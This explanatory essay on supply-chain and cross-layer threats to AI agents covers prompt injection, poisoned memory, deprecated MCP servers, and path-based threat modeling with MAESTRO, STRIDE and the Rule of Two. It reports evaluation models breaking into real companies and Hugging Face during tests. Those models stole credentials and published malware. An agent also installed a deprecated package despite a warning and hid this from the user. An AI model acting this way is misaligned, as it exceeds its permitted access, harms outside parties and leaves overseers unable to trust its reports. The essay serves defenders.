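In all five cases, an attacker supplied the bad component or stole access to a good one. An agent can also choose a poor component with no attacker involved. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* reports that the security company Glow Labs studied transcripts of real sessions with AI coding agents and found agents installing deprecated MCP servers, which their makers have withdrawn and no longer repair.

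In a typical case, a developer asks the agent to set up an MCP server for GitHub. GitHub maintains one, but the agent installs an older reference server from Anthropic, whose repository carries a notice that it will receive no security updates. In 98% of the sessions, the agent appears to have taken the old package's name from the model's training data. In the other 2%, the user had asked for the old package by name.

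Glow looked only at sessions in which a deprecated server was installed or suggested, so the 98% figure concerns the cause of the mistake, not how often agents make it. The pattern appears to be general, since Glow saw it in Claude Code, Cursor, OpenAI's Codex CLI and two other Claude products, with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

Glow found four serious flaws in these old servers. The worst is in a server that lets an agent control a web browser. An attacker could use prompt injection to make the agent start a different program instead of the browser and run commands on the machine. Because the developer has approved web browsing, the agent's software treats the command as approved too. When Glow reported the flaw, the maintainers replied that they had archived the server in May 2025 and would not fix it, though they would consider marking the package as deprecated on npm.

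No one is known to have exploited these flaws, so an operator who finds one of the servers has reason to replace it but not to assume that anything was stolen.

The number of installations is probably large. Developers and their agents have downloaded the deprecated packages from npm more than 17.3 million times since July 2025, and five of the packages are among npm's hundred most popular for MCP. But we can't tell from the download count whether an agent or a person chose the package. Many of the downloads may come from configurations written before the servers were withdrawn, which fetch the package again on each new machine.

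Ordinary security tools tend to miss the servers. Agents usually start them with npx, a command that downloads and runs an npm package in one step, so the package never enters the project's dependency file. The flaws have no entries in the public register of vulnerabilities. Monitoring software on the machine detects only a trusted program installing a public package, which developers do routinely.

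Telling the agent to check packages before installing them is unreliable. In one session the agent looked up a package, received the message that it was deprecated, installed it anyway and did not tell the user. A rule in the software around the model that blocks deprecated packages would not depend on the model's judgement.

Nadav Claude Cohen, a researcher at Glow, says several groups could act, though each option has a drawback. The makers of coding agents could block or flag deprecated servers, but all of them would have to do it. Model developers could update their models' knowledge, which is expensive. The packages' owners could repair the flaws, which Cohen considers the only fix that protects people who keep using the old servers. Security companies could check each command before the agent runs it, which Cohen says works today. Glow is itself a security company and so has an interest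 in that last recommendation, but many coding agents do have a mechanism for such checks.

npm's rules do not allow the packages to be removed. An owner may withdraw a package only if it has a single owner, it had fewer than 300 downloads in the past week, and no other public package depends on it. The old GitHub server has six owners and had 185,239 downloads in a single week. npm removes malware, but Cohen found no case of it removing a package for being vulnerable.

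An attacker can exploit the same reliance on memory. Models sometimes generate plausible names for packages that don't exist, and Yang and colleagues cite research showing that these names are predictable and recur across models and prompts. An attacker can therefore register one of the names in advance and wait for an agent to request it. The request, which would otherwise have failed, then installs the attacker's code.

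Attackers also seem to be designing packages to attract coding agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious npm Dependency Linked to AI Assisted Commit Targets Crypto Wallets* describes a campaign that the security company ReversingLabs calls PromptMink and attributes to a North Korean state group. In February 2026, a code change reportedly written with the help of Anthropic's Claude Opus added a malicious package posing as a validation tool to an autonomous trading agent. The package stole secrets and exposed the owners' cryptocurrency wallets.

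The group published useful-looking packages for developers to find, and put the malware in secondary packages that these installed as dependencies. Over seven months, ReversingLabs tracked more than 60 packages and 300 versions. A person and a model made the change together, so it is unclear from the record which of them picked the package. The case does show that build dependencies are hard to separate from run-time choices, since the trading agent's dependency was an ordinary npm package that an AI agent may well have selected.

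### Does a document count as a component?

Instruction files and the web pages an agent reads while it works are both text. If a malicious instruction file counts as a supply-chain attack, it is unclear why a malicious web page would not.

Yang and colleagues argue that both belong to the supply chain. A retrieved document is in effect a dependency, because it comes from outside and influences what the agent does. Somebody who plants false text in a wiki or a forum for an agent to find is therefore in the position of a supplier. The text may also behave like a malicious package. In an attack called AgentPoison, researchers planted records in an agent's memory or document store that stayed dormant until a particular trigger appeared in a later request. They reported success rates above 80%.

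Prompt Security, a company that sells protection for AI systems, reaches the same conclusion. It recommends that a supply-chain review include any source that can shape what the agent does, including repository instructions, retrieved pages and installed skills. By listing these sources, a team would at least learn which ones strangers can edit.

OWASP's ASI04 category is for the tools, prompt packs and other components that an agent loads. OWASP mostly puts documents in other categories. In Sotiropoulos's account, PDFs, emails and retrieved passages with hidden instructions come under ASI01, the hijacking of an agent's goals. False material in an agent's memory or document store comes under ASI06, memory and context poisoning.

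The best reason for this division is that the usual supply-chain defences don't work on most documents. The expense-claims agent reads every receipt that employees send. If each receipt were a component, each employee would be a supplier, and the operator would need to vet, pin and record thousands of items that did not exist the day before. Nor can the operator pin an email before it is written. A signature would prove who sent the email, but an honest employee can forward a malicious one. The operator does better to assume that any such document may be hostile and to limit what the agent can do after reading it.

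OWASP does not apply this division strictly. Sotiropoulos's example of ASI04 is a tool that connects an agent to GitHub. An attacker crafts data that the tool reads, the tool's output then suggests further actions, and the agent carries them out with its own credentials. The tool is genuine and unaltered, and only the text passing through it is hostile, so the example is hard to distinguish from the emails and PDFs under ASI01.

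The choice of category matters more for preventing an attack than for the harm it does. Prompt Security itself points out that shaping a model's intent rarely does damage alone. The damage depends on whether the agent has the credentials, tools and approval to act on that intent. A payment limit, for example, protects the expense-claims agent equally well from a bad skill and a bad receipt.

A reasonable test for deciding which text to vet and record is whether the operator has adopted it for repeated use. An instruction file and a skill's written instructions both pass, because each has an author and a version history, applies to every session, and can be reviewed and pinned. In the expense-claims agent, the travel policy in the document store also passes if an outside firm supplied it, but a hotel receipt does not.

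Some sources fall in between. For example, the agent might use a public web page of exchange rates to convert foreign receipts. Nobody installed that page, and its owner may not know the agent exists. But a false rate would alter every foreign claim until someone noticed, so the operator should treat the page as a component and know who can change it.

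## Why layer-by-layer analysis can miss these threats

Suppose a company asks seven specialists to review its expense-claims agent, one for each of MAESTRO's original layers, and all seven approve their layer. There is a simple argument that the agent may still be unsafe:

1. The company wants something to be true of whole paths through the system, for instance that employees' bank details never reach anyone who shouldn't have them.
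2. A specialist who reviews one layer has to assume something about the layers around it.
3. Nobody checks those assumptions.
4. So every layer can pass its review while the system as a whole fails.

The claim about whole paths holds for data leakage, because a leak moves data from a place where it belongs to one where it doesn't, but it doesn't hold for every security requirement. If the company wants none of its containers to run a malicious version of LiteLLM, someone can check each container separately, because the connections between containers don't affect the result. Layer-by-layer analysis suits requirements of this kind.

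It is hard to review one layer without making assumptions about its neighbours. If the specialist who reviews the monitoring service supposed that any data might arrive in the traces, they would have to treat every log as if it held bank details, and reject a service that is adequate for harmless records. Most reviewers will instead ask what the traces normally contain and base their review on the answer.

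The weakest step in the argument is the claim that nobody checks. An engineer who reviews all seven layers alone will probably remember in layer 5 what they saw in layer 2. The claim is more plausible when different teams or companies do the reviews. With the invented expenses rule, for example, the reviewer of the document store might assume that the company's own model adds nothing false. Only evidence from real organisations can show how often this happens. But the conclusion is only that every layer *can* pass while the whole system fails, and one small example is enough to prove that.

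### A secret that two layers reveal together

The example uses exclusive-or, written ⊕, which compares two strings of bits position by position and gives 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. Suppose the monitoring system (layer 5) logs a four-bit secret after combining it with a random key, and a status page in the infrastructure (layer 4) displays the key.

| Value | Bits | Who can see it |
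|---|---|---|
| Secret | 1011 | Nobody outside the system |
| Key | 0110 | Anyone who can open the status page |
| Log entry (secret ⊕ key) | 1101 | Anyone who can read the logs |

The log entry reveals nothing by itself. The system picks the key at random from the 16 possible four-bit strings, each equally likely, without regard to the secret. For any secret s and any log entry l, exactly one key turns s into l, namely s ⊕ l. Therefore:

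P(log = l | secret = s) = P(key = s ⊕ l) = 1/16

The probability is the same for every secret, so a person who reads 1101 in the log learns nothing about which of the 16 possible secrets is correct. A person who reads only the key learns nothing either, because the system chose the key independently of the secret. But someone who has both can compute 1101 ⊕ 0110 = 1011, which is the whole secret.

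One reviewer could therefore correctly prove that the log is harmless on its own, and another could prove the same about the status page, even though the system as a whole leaks everything.

Most engineers know that keys are sensitive and would object to a page that displayed one. The problem is harder to spot when the second value doesn't look like a key. A company might replace employees' names with staff numbers in its traces of expense claims, while a directory in another layer lists the numbers next to the names. Neither layer alone shows who claimed for what, but a reader with access to both can work it out.

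### Why checking pairs isn't enough

Checking seven layers in pairs takes 7 × 6 / 2 = 21 reviews, compared with 7 for checking each layer separately. Pairwise checks would catch the example above but would miss a secret that the system splits three ways. With two random keys, 0110 and 0011, the log entry for the secret 1011 becomes 1011 ⊕ 0110 ⊕ 0011 = 1110. Recovering the secret requires all three visible values, because any two are unrelated to it.

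To rule out every such case, an analyst would have to consider each combination of two or more layers. With seven layers there are 2⁷ − 7 − 1 = 120 combinations, and in the ten-layer version of MAESTRO there are 1,013. The actual work would be less, since many combinations have no data running between their layers and one check may cover several combinations. However, these counts don't include the different orders in which data can pass through the same layers. The number of combinations explains why a team that has finished its seven reviews may have covered only a small part of what could go wrong.

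### Connecting two secure systems

Computer scientists met this problem in the 1980s, when they were trying to prove that computers could keep classified data separate from public data. They used a property called non-interference, which holds if nothing that happens on the confidential side affects what people on the public side can observe. *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (McCullough, 1988) showed that when engineers connect systems that each have a property of this kind, the combined system may not have it.

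Two programs, A and B, can illustrate this. A receives confidential messages from outside, and each program sends the other a random number of confidential messages. At a signal, both programs stop, and each publishes "odd" or "even" for the total number of confidential messages it sent and received.

A's word alone reveals nothing about the messages from outside, because A's random traffic could have made the total odd or even regardless of what arrived. B's word alone also reveals nothing about what B received. But both totals include every message between the two programs, so they differ only by the number of messages from outside. If one program publishes "odd" and the other "even", that number must be odd.

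The traffic between A and B plays the same role as the key in the exclusive-or example. This case is more worrying because neither program exposes the traffic. The leak comes entirely from connecting the programs, which makes the same randomness protect both A and B.

Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that connecting two systems preserves non-interference if there is no feedback, meaning that information flows from one system to the other and never returns. In the example, if B sent its messages to a third program instead of back to A, they would no longer be in A's total, and comparing the two words would reveal nothing. Zakinthinos and Lee also gave a method of connecting systems that preserves non-interference even with feedback.

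Agents contain many feedback loops. A model calls a tool, reads the result and uses it to write the next call, and it may save notes to read in a later task. The reassuring half of the theorem therefore applies to few agents.

Ordinary engineering methods for combining parts of a system don't ensure secrecy. Many requirements, such as "the agent never pays the same claim twice", concern a single run of a system, and a well-developed theory covers how to combine parts that meet them. But secrecy also depends on what else could have happened, because an observer learns something whenever what they see rules out a possibility. McLean (1996), in *A general theory of composition for a class of "possibilistic" properties*, notes that the best-known principle for combining parts, due to Abadi and Lamport, does not apply to such information-flow properties.

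These theorems concern mathematical models much simpler than an agent stack, but they show that proving a security property for each part doesn't prove it for the whole. A specialist who reviews one layer of an agent will rarely prove anything like non-interference, and a completed checklist for each layer is even weaker evidence that the whole agent is secure.

### The confused deputy

Integrity, which means protecting data from improper changes, can fail in the same way as secrecy. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a lightly altered true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. Tymshare had also given the compiler permission to write files in the compiler's directory, so that it could record statistics about how people used the programming language. That directory also held the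 company's billing records. One customer learned the name of the billing file and named it as the destination for the debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the records.

Each part worked as intended, since the compiler wrote to the file the customer had named and the operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission. Hardy points out that the debugging output code was correct when it was written and became wrong later, when someone added the permission. A reviewer would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file to notice this.

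Hardy traces the problem to the compiler having two sets of permissions, the customer's and its own, and no way to specify which to use for each file. Tymshare's engineers added a command for switching between the two, but some programs needed more than two. Hardy came to prefer capabilities, each of which both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. The customer would then have had to give the compiler a capability for the billing file, which an ordinary customer would not have. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk later gave the first formal definition of a program free from such attacks.

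An agent can easily become a confused deputy without prompt injection. The expense-claims agent might log in to the claims system with its own account, which can read everyone's claims. If an employee asks about a colleague's hotel bill, the agent may look it up. The login system has identified the employee correctly (layer 6), the framework has called the right tool (layer 3), and the claims system has received a request from a valid account (layer 7). *Cross-Layer Threat Scenarios* lists this combination as one of its patterns.

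Following Hardy, a developer could have the agent pass on a permission that covers only the claims of the employee who is asking. This would stop the employee from reading a colleague's records, but a malicious email could still cause the agent to send the employee's own records to a stranger.

### Experiments with STRIDE

If separate reviews miss many threats, analysts who examine the connections between parts should find more than those who examine only the parts. Researchers have tested this with two forms of STRIDE. Analysts using STRIDE per element examine each part of a system diagram by itself, while those using STRIDE per interaction examine pairs of parts that exchange data.

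*Two architectural threat analysis techniques compared* (Tuma and Scandariato, 2018) describes a controlled experiment in which 110 master's students, in 27 teams, looked for threats in a home-monitoring system. The result went against the argument for examining parts together. Teams that examined parts in isolation found on average 62% of the threats in their diagrams, while teams that examined pairs found 49%, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.028). The part-by-part teams also found more correct threats per hour, but that difference could have been due to chance. In both groups, about 60% of the reported threats were real.

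The students were mostly new to security. Both groups said their method was easy to learn, but the pairs method has more complex documentation. Its reference table links types of interaction to threats in 72 places, compared with 20 in the table for single parts. The scoring may also have favoured analysis of single parts, because a threat counted as correct only if the team had put it at the right location in the diagram. This rule suits a fault in one place better than a path through several. Even the pairs method covers only two parts at a time, which is much less than a whole path.

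*A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2022) repeated the comparison with 45 students, nearly all working in teams of two. This time the pairs method did slightly better, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Most of its lead in correct threats per hour came from one team that found ten threats in 55 minutes. Without that team, its average falls from 3.57 to about 2.8, close to the other group's 2.5. The replication didn't measure the share of threats each team found, so it can't confirm or overturn the one significant result from 2018.

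A third study, *Finding Security Threats That Matter*, did look at whole paths. Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues observed professional teams at a truck maker and at a company that develops and tests self-driving technology. At each company, one team used STRIDE per element and another used eSTRIDE, in which analysts follow something valuable from its source to its destination. At the truck maker, for instance, the analysts followed a software update from the company's storage to the vehicle.

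| Study | Measure | Single parts | Wider scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuma and Scandariato | Share of threats found | 62% | 49% (pairs) |
| Tuma and Scandariato | Correct threats per hour | 4.35 | 3.27 (pairs) |
| Mbaka and Tuma | Correct threats per hour | 2.5 | 3.57 (pairs) |
| Tuma and colleagues, truck maker | Correct threats | 12 | 13 (paths) |
| Tuma and colleagues, truck maker | High-priority threats | 4 | 8 (paths) |
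| Tuma and colleagues, self-driving company | Correct threats | 40 | 32 (paths) |
| Tuma and colleagues, self-driving company | High-priority threats | 6 | 15 (paths) |

The teams that followed paths found about as many threats per hour as the others, but at least twice as many serious ones. This is the best experimental support for the argument, but it is limited. There were only four teams, each with three or four people. Analysts using eSTRIDE also rank what is valuable before they begin and skip the less important parts, so the gain may have come from the ranking rather than the paths. At the self-driving company, the path team also missed two serious threats that the other team found.

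None of the three studies involved an AI agent. Together, they suggest that a company would be unwise to replace its layer reviews with path analysis, but has some reason to add path analysis for its most valuable data.

### Contracts between layers

Someone who favours layer-by-layer work could reply that the reviewers only need to write down their assumptions. In the exclusive-or example, the log reviewer would record that the log is safe only while the key stays secret. The infrastructure reviewer would then search for the key and find it on the status page. Each specialist would still examine one layer, but would check it against the assumptions the others had recorded.

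Separate reviews can establish something about the whole system if the reviewers check a property that still holds when the parts are connected. McCullough's solution was restrictiveness, a stricter property than non-interference. Unlike non-interference, restrictiveness is preserved when engineers connect systems that have it.

It is hard to know what to put in the contract. Someone has to think about both layers at once to realise that the log depends on the key, so contracts record the results of cross-layer analysis but don't replace it. They can also go out of date. Tymshare's engineers could have written an accurate contract for the compiler, but it would have become wrong the day they added the new permission.

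Developers also cannot guarantee that a current language model will never treat text in a document as an instruction. They have to get guarantees from ordinary software around the model, such as code that limits which tools the model can call after it reads an outside email.

### Frameworks that already look across layers

MAESTRO includes more than layer-by-layer analysis. *Cross-Layer Threat Scenarios* describes cross-layer threats as the most valuable findings of a MAESTRO analysis and requires every threat model to include a search for them. The criticism therefore applies to teams that list threats for each of the seven layers but skip this search.

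The step depends on seven patterns given in the chapter, including an attacker who deletes log entries so that fraud stays within normal limits, and poisoned data that leads one agent to pass bad decisions to others. Each pattern involves a different set of layers, so they match seven of the 120 possible combinations. One is a general pattern of cascading trust failure that covers all layers, which makes the list broader than the count suggests. But none describes a simple leak of bank details from the document store into a log. An analyst who works through only the patterns could miss such a leak, even though MAESTRO's general description of cross-layer data leakage covers it.

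### Single faults and the July 2026 incidents

Many incidents also began with an ordinary fault in one place, and fixing that fault would have prevented them. For example, an operator who had pinned LiteLLM would have avoided the March attack without any cross-layer analysis. Two disclosures from July 2026 help test this objection more closely. OpenAI and Anthropic each reported that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Both companies had run the tests without some of the safeguards on their released products, to measure what the models could do.

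Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports the company's findings from a review of 141,006 evaluation runs. The models were told to retrieve hidden information from a fictional target and that they were in a simulation without internet access. However, a misconfiguration had left the machines online, and neither Anthropic nor its evaluation partner, Irregular, knew. In one incident, a model took credentials from a real company and accessed a database containing several hundred rows of its data. In another, a model published a malicious package on PyPI, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour.

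Huang (2026), in *MAESTRO Analysis of OpenAI and Anthropic Agent Hacking Incidents*, concludes that "the threats live in the seams" between layers. In Anthropic's case, someone auditing only the infrastructure would find a misconfigured container, and someone auditing only the evaluation would find an incorrect sentence in the instructions, neither of which looks serious. Huang argues that only the contradiction between them explains why the models attacked real companies as part of an exercise.

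That may explain the attacks, but preventing them would have been simpler. A defender doesn't need to trace the whole path of an incident, as an investigator does, and only has to break it at one point. In a later assessment, Anthropic wrote that the incidents would not have occurred if the environments had been offline as intended. Huang agrees on the remedy and puts blocking outbound connections first. An engineer who tested the connection before each run could have found the fault without reading the instructions.

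However, the engineer would have needed to know that the machines were supposed to be offline. Many containers have internet access for good reasons, so the open connection was a fault only because it contradicted the agent's instructions. Anthropic attributes the error to a misunderstanding with Irregular, which is an example of an unchecked assumption between two parties. Huang's second remedy is in effect a contract between layers. One file states what the agent may reach, and software uses that file to write the agent's instructions, configure the firewall and test that the firewall matches the instructions.

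The models were also at fault. In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which models don't behave as their developers intend. In September, after finding a fourth incident, it revised this view and concluded that its models had explained away evidence that they were on the real internet, and had acted recklessly to complete their tasks. When Anthropic simulated the PyPI incident, the model responsible, Claude Mythos 5, took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Training had apparently reduced the problem, but a working network block would have protected outsiders from all three models.

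OpenAI's case is harder to reduce to a single fault. According to OpenAI (2026), the models had no direct internet access and could only install software packages through an internal service, which could reach the internet to fetch them. According to OpenAI's technical report, the models found previously unknown flaws in the service and used it to reach the internet. They then looked for answers to the evaluation and guessed that Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets, might have them. Between 11 and 13 July, they compromised part of Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

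Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) came out on 16 July, before the company knew whose agents were responsible. It reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with public models. Mitchell's *Hugging Face hit by AI agent intrusion in production* (2026) reports that the company also checked its container images and published packages and found them clean. These findings mattered beyond Hugging Face because many agent stacks use models from the site.

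Huang's view that the same two remedies would also have stopped most of this chain is doubtful. The proposed network test tries to contact outside sites from the evaluation container and cancels the run if any responds. The container would probably have passed, because OpenAI's controls did refuse an agent's direct attempt to reach the internet. Huang also recommends testing for a go-between that silently forwards traffic, but this service did so only after the models had exploited it.

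A stricter limit could have worked, such as loading the service with packages in advance and then disconnecting it. But an engineer would think of this only by considering the path, including what the container's neighbours could reach. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes new network controls that should prevent one compromised service from opening a route to the internet by itself.

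The objection still has some force, because other single controls might have been enough. OpenAI normally uses automated monitors to read its models' written reasoning, but did not run them on these evaluations. It later found that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* similarly draws familiar lessons from the incident, such as isolating whatever runs code and giving out only short-lived credentials. OpenAI, however, came closer to Huang's conclusion when it warned that agents can combine weaknesses into attack paths that "may not be apparent when individual weaknesses are assessed separately".

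The events before the break-in are better evidence that assumptions go unchecked. OpenAI's security monitoring raised alerts on 27 June and 5 July, although Huang, writing before the technical report came out, believed that neither company's evaluation monitoring had noticed anything. An internal team had also seen an agent use the package service as a message board in late May, along with cases of forbidden internet access. When the service failed in early July, the responders removed a shared credential and blocked the flaws they knew about. The leaders of that response did not understand that agents had been using the service to work together. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day.

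## Finding cross-layer threats by mapping data flows

Layers can pass separate reviews and still combine into an unsafe system, so an analyst needs a way to search for threats between them. In the original version of MAESTRO, Huang gives a procedure with six steps:

1. Divide the system into the seven layers, and define the agent's capabilities, goals and interactions.
2. Go through the list of threats for each layer and pick out those that apply.
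3. Identify cross-layer threats.
4. Rate each threat by its likelihood and impact.
5. Plan how to deal with the most important ones.
6. Carry out the plan and keep monitoring for new threats.

Huang explains the cross-layer step in two sentences: the analyst should study the interactions between layers and consider how a weakness in one could affect others. Huang also lists the five kinds of cross-layer threat, but doesn't explain how to record the interactions or how to tell when the search is complete, so two analysts could follow this step carefully on the same system and identify different threats.

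The later MAESTRO playbook, first released on 13 February 2026 (*Changelog*, 2026), expands the procedure to ten phases, which are described in *MAESTRO Threat Modeling Process*. In one phase, the analyst groups components into zones by how much the company trusts them, then checks the controls wherever data passes between zones. In another, the analyst follows each valuable asset from creation to deletion and flags any point where sensitive data enters a less trusted zone. This phase should catch bank details in a monitoring vendor's traces. But the playbook still doesn't give a method for making sure every flow is traced.

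### Searching a graph for forbidden paths

Programmers have long had such a method for single programs, called source-to-sink analysis or taint analysis. A tool marks data from a chosen source and follows it through the code. It raises an alert if the data can reach a dangerous operation, called a sink, without first passing a suitable check.

*VIPER-MCP* (2026) applies this to the code of MCP servers. It treats the inputs to a server's tools as sources and runs a separate search for each type of flaw, because a check that prevents one flaw may not prevent another. For example, validating a web address may stop a server from contacting a forbidden site, but it won't stop an attacker from running commands. *Unsafe by Flow* (2026) also searches in the opposite direction, for outside content that a server fetches and returns to the model, since this content can include instructions from an outsider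 even if the server handles every request safely.

An analyst can use the same approach on an agent stack by treating whole components as the points on a graph:

1. Draw each component as a node, and draw an arrow wherever data can pass from one node to another.
2. Mark the arrows that cross a trust boundary.
3. Write down each rule as a set of sources, a set of sinks and the checks that make a flow acceptable.
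4. Remove the arrows that an acceptable check guards.
5. Start at each source and follow the remaining arrows. If they lead to a sink, the path breaks the rule.

Let V be the components, E the flows between them, and B the flows guarded by an acceptable check. A rule with sources S and sinks T holds if the graph (V, E \ B) has no path from S to T.

The search only has to follow each arrow once per rule, so a person can do it by hand for a small system. The analyst also doesn't have to review all 120 combinations of MAESTRO's seven layers, because they follow only the flows that exist.

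An analyst can read ordinary code to see which inputs affect which outputs, but a language model may repeat or act on anything in its input. The safest assumption is therefore that everything entering the model can affect everything leaving it, although this produces some false alarms. An arrow on the map has to represent influence as well as copying, because a malicious email can cause a payment even if none of its words reach the payment system.

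A filter that tries to detect prompt injection probably shouldn't count as a check. *The Attacker Moves Second*, a study by 14 researchers that Willison discusses in *New prompt injection papers* (2025), tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. Almost no attacks had succeeded against most of these defences in their original evaluations. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, they got past most of them more than 90% of the time. A filter like this makes an attack harder, but the arrow should stay on the graph.

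A real check can also fail if data can bypass it. MAESTRO's *Case Studies* summarises a threat from OWASP's expense case in which a workflow flaw lets the agent go from gathering data to approving a claim without validating it. The analyst should remove an arrow only if the software makes the check unavoidable.

### Mapping the expense-claims agent

Suppose the expense-claims agent's document store holds employees' bank details as well as the travel policy, and an outside provider runs the language model. The framework, gateway library and container can count as one node, the "agent program", because the same company controls them and they share the same permissions. The graph then has eight nodes and eight flows.

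| Flow | From | To | What it carries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | People who send email | Agent program | Messages and receipts |
| 2 | Document store | Agent program | Policy passages and bank details |
| 3 | Agent program | Language model | The claim, policy passages and bank details |
| 4 | Language model | Agent program | Requests to use tools |
| 5 | Agent program | Payment system | Amounts and bank details |
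| 6 | Agent program | People who receive email | Replies |
| 7 | Agent program | Monitoring vendor | Full traces |
| 8 | Agent program | Any other internet address | Whatever code in the container sends |

All of these flows except flow 2 cross a trust boundary. Flow 8 would not appear in the agent's design, because nobody intends the agent to use it. It exists if the container can connect to any address, and the malicious LiteLLM releases relied on this kind of connection to send out stolen credentials.

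The company has two rules. The first is that private data must not reach outside parties, except for the payment system, which needs bank details. The second is that text from outside must not trigger a payment unless a person has approved the payment. Without this exception the agent couldn't work, since every claim begins with an email.

The search finds five forbidden paths.

| Forbidden path | Rule it breaks | One change that cuts it |
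|---|---|---|
| Document store → agent program → monitoring vendor | Private data | Remove bank details from traces before sending them |
| Document store → agent program → language model | Private data | Give the model a staff number, and let the payment tool look up the account |
| Document store → agent program → language model → agent program → people who receive email | Private data | Let the agent send email only to staff addresses |
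| Document store → agent program → any other internet address | Private data | Let the container connect only to approved addresses |
| People who send email → agent program → language model → agent program → payment system | Payments | Make the payment system wait for a person's approval |

Two of the paths go through the agent program twice because the framework carries out the model's requests. The graph also contains shorter versions of both that skip the model, and the same changes also block these shorter paths.

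The path to the monitoring vendor is the easiest to overlook, because no attacker is involved and every component works as intended. The agent is allowed to read the bank details and to send traces to the vendor. In MAESTRO's terms, the path runs from layer 2 through layer 3 to layer 5. Huang's general advice to use secure protocols between layers wouldn't help, because encryption protects the traces only in transit and the vendor can still read them.

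One larger change would cut all four paths that break the private-data rule. The company could keep bank details only in the payment system and have the agent send that system a staff number and an amount. The agent program would then receive bank details only when employees type them into emails (flow 1), so removing bank details from traces would still be worthwhile.

How well the payments rule works depends on where the company puts the approval step. If the step is part of the agent program, a malicious library in the same container could skip the step by using the payment credentials directly, so the payment system should enforce the approval. Bishop Fox describes a related mistake in which a flight-booking agent can write to the approvals database, so someone could manipulate the agent into granting an approval itself. An analyst can find this kind of mistake by treating the approval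 records as another sink and searching for paths to them.

A spending limit would reduce the loss from a false receipt and may be more practical than asking a person to approve every taxi fare. It would not block the payment path, though, because the receipt could still lead to a payment below the limit.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Two rules published in 2025 offer a quicker check for teams that won't draw a graph for every agent. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) gives that name to the combination behind EchoLeak: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. An agent with all three is open to data theft.

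This amounts to a source-to-sink search that treats the whole agent as a single node. If any input can affect any output, the analyst only has to check what connects to the agent, not trace the flows inside it. The expense-claims agent fails the test because it reads bank details, receives email from strangers and can send email.

The combination can occur within one tool. Willison's example is GitHub's official MCP server, which could read problem reports written by anyone, read private code, and publish proposed changes that contained that code. More often, users create the combination by connecting tools from different sources. When researchers find such an attack on a single product, the vendor usually closes the route by which data leaves, but nobody is responsible for doing so when a user has combined several vendors' tools.

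The trifecta covers only data theft. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers other harmful actions too. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

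Changing state includes making a payment or deleting a file. An agent that needs all three properties should not work autonomously. It needs a person's approval or some other reliable check.

In Meta's example, an email assistant could read only messages from trusted senders (leaving B and C), work without access to private data (leaving A and C), or send messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft (leaving A and B). An agent's properties can also change during a session. It could, for instance, research a question on the internet, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

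Willison welcomed the rule but soon added a note to *New prompt injection papers* about a problem with it. Meta's diagram marked the combination of untrustworthy inputs and the ability to change state as safe, but this combination can do harm even without private data. Suppose the company moves all bank details into the payment system, so that the expense-claims agent no longer sees any private data. A fraudulent email could still cause a payment. The agent would pass Meta's test unless the payment system counts as a "sensitive system" under property B. It probably should count, but a developer in a hurry might check only for private data.

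Both checks also miss threats that don't involve an attacker's text. If the expense-claims agent read only trusted messages, it would satisfy the Rule of Two and avoid the trifecta, but it would still send bank details to the monitoring vendor and could still pay a claim based on a rule the model had invented. A malicious library could also steal its credentials without any prompt. Meta acknowledges that the Rule of Two does not protect against hallucinations, agents' mistakes or excessive privileges, and that a user may approve a warning without reading it.

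Counting by session is also difficult when an agent has memory. The agent might save part of a stranger's email and read it back a week later, in a session with no new outside input. That session has property A, but a developer who looks only at its current inputs could miss this. The arrows into and out of the memory on a graph would show it.

### KnotScryer and combinations of clean skills

Drawing a graph by hand becomes impractical when users can choose from thousands of skills. *Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses a tool called KnotScryer to automate the search for skills that are harmless individually but dangerous together.

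In one example, the first skill reads projects on the code-hosting site GitLab and the second installs and runs software. An attacker writes instructions in a public problem report. The agent reads the report with the first skill and follows the instructions with the second. The agent checks whether it is allowed to use each skill, but not whether the output of one is allowed to trigger the other.

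KnotScryer begins by summarising each skill from its written instructions and scripts. The summary records the skill's inputs and outputs, what it does, who can see its results and which trust boundaries it crosses. It also records the evidence for each claim. KnotScryer then draws an arrow from an output o of one skill to an input i of another only if four conditions hold:

(o, i) ∈ E ⟺ Compatible(o, i) ∧ Observable(o) ∧ Controllable(i) ∧ Evidenced(o, i)

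- **Compatible:** the input can accept that type of data. A web address can go into a text field, for instance.
- **Observable:** the agent can see the output. One security scanner writes its results to a local log that the agent doesn't see, so its output gets no arrow.
- **Controllable:** the agent can supply the input. One skill requires an access token that the agent can't provide, so it receives no arrow.
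- **Evidenced:** the skills' own files support the claims that the output is visible and the input controllable.

An arrow means only that data could pass, which is often harmless. KnotScryer therefore searches the graph with four policies, each with sources, forbidden sinks and conditions that make a flow acceptable.

| Policy | Source | Forbidden sink | What makes the flow acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
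| Data exfiltration | Private or secret data | Sending data out without authorisation | Cleaning, declassification or explicit authorisation |
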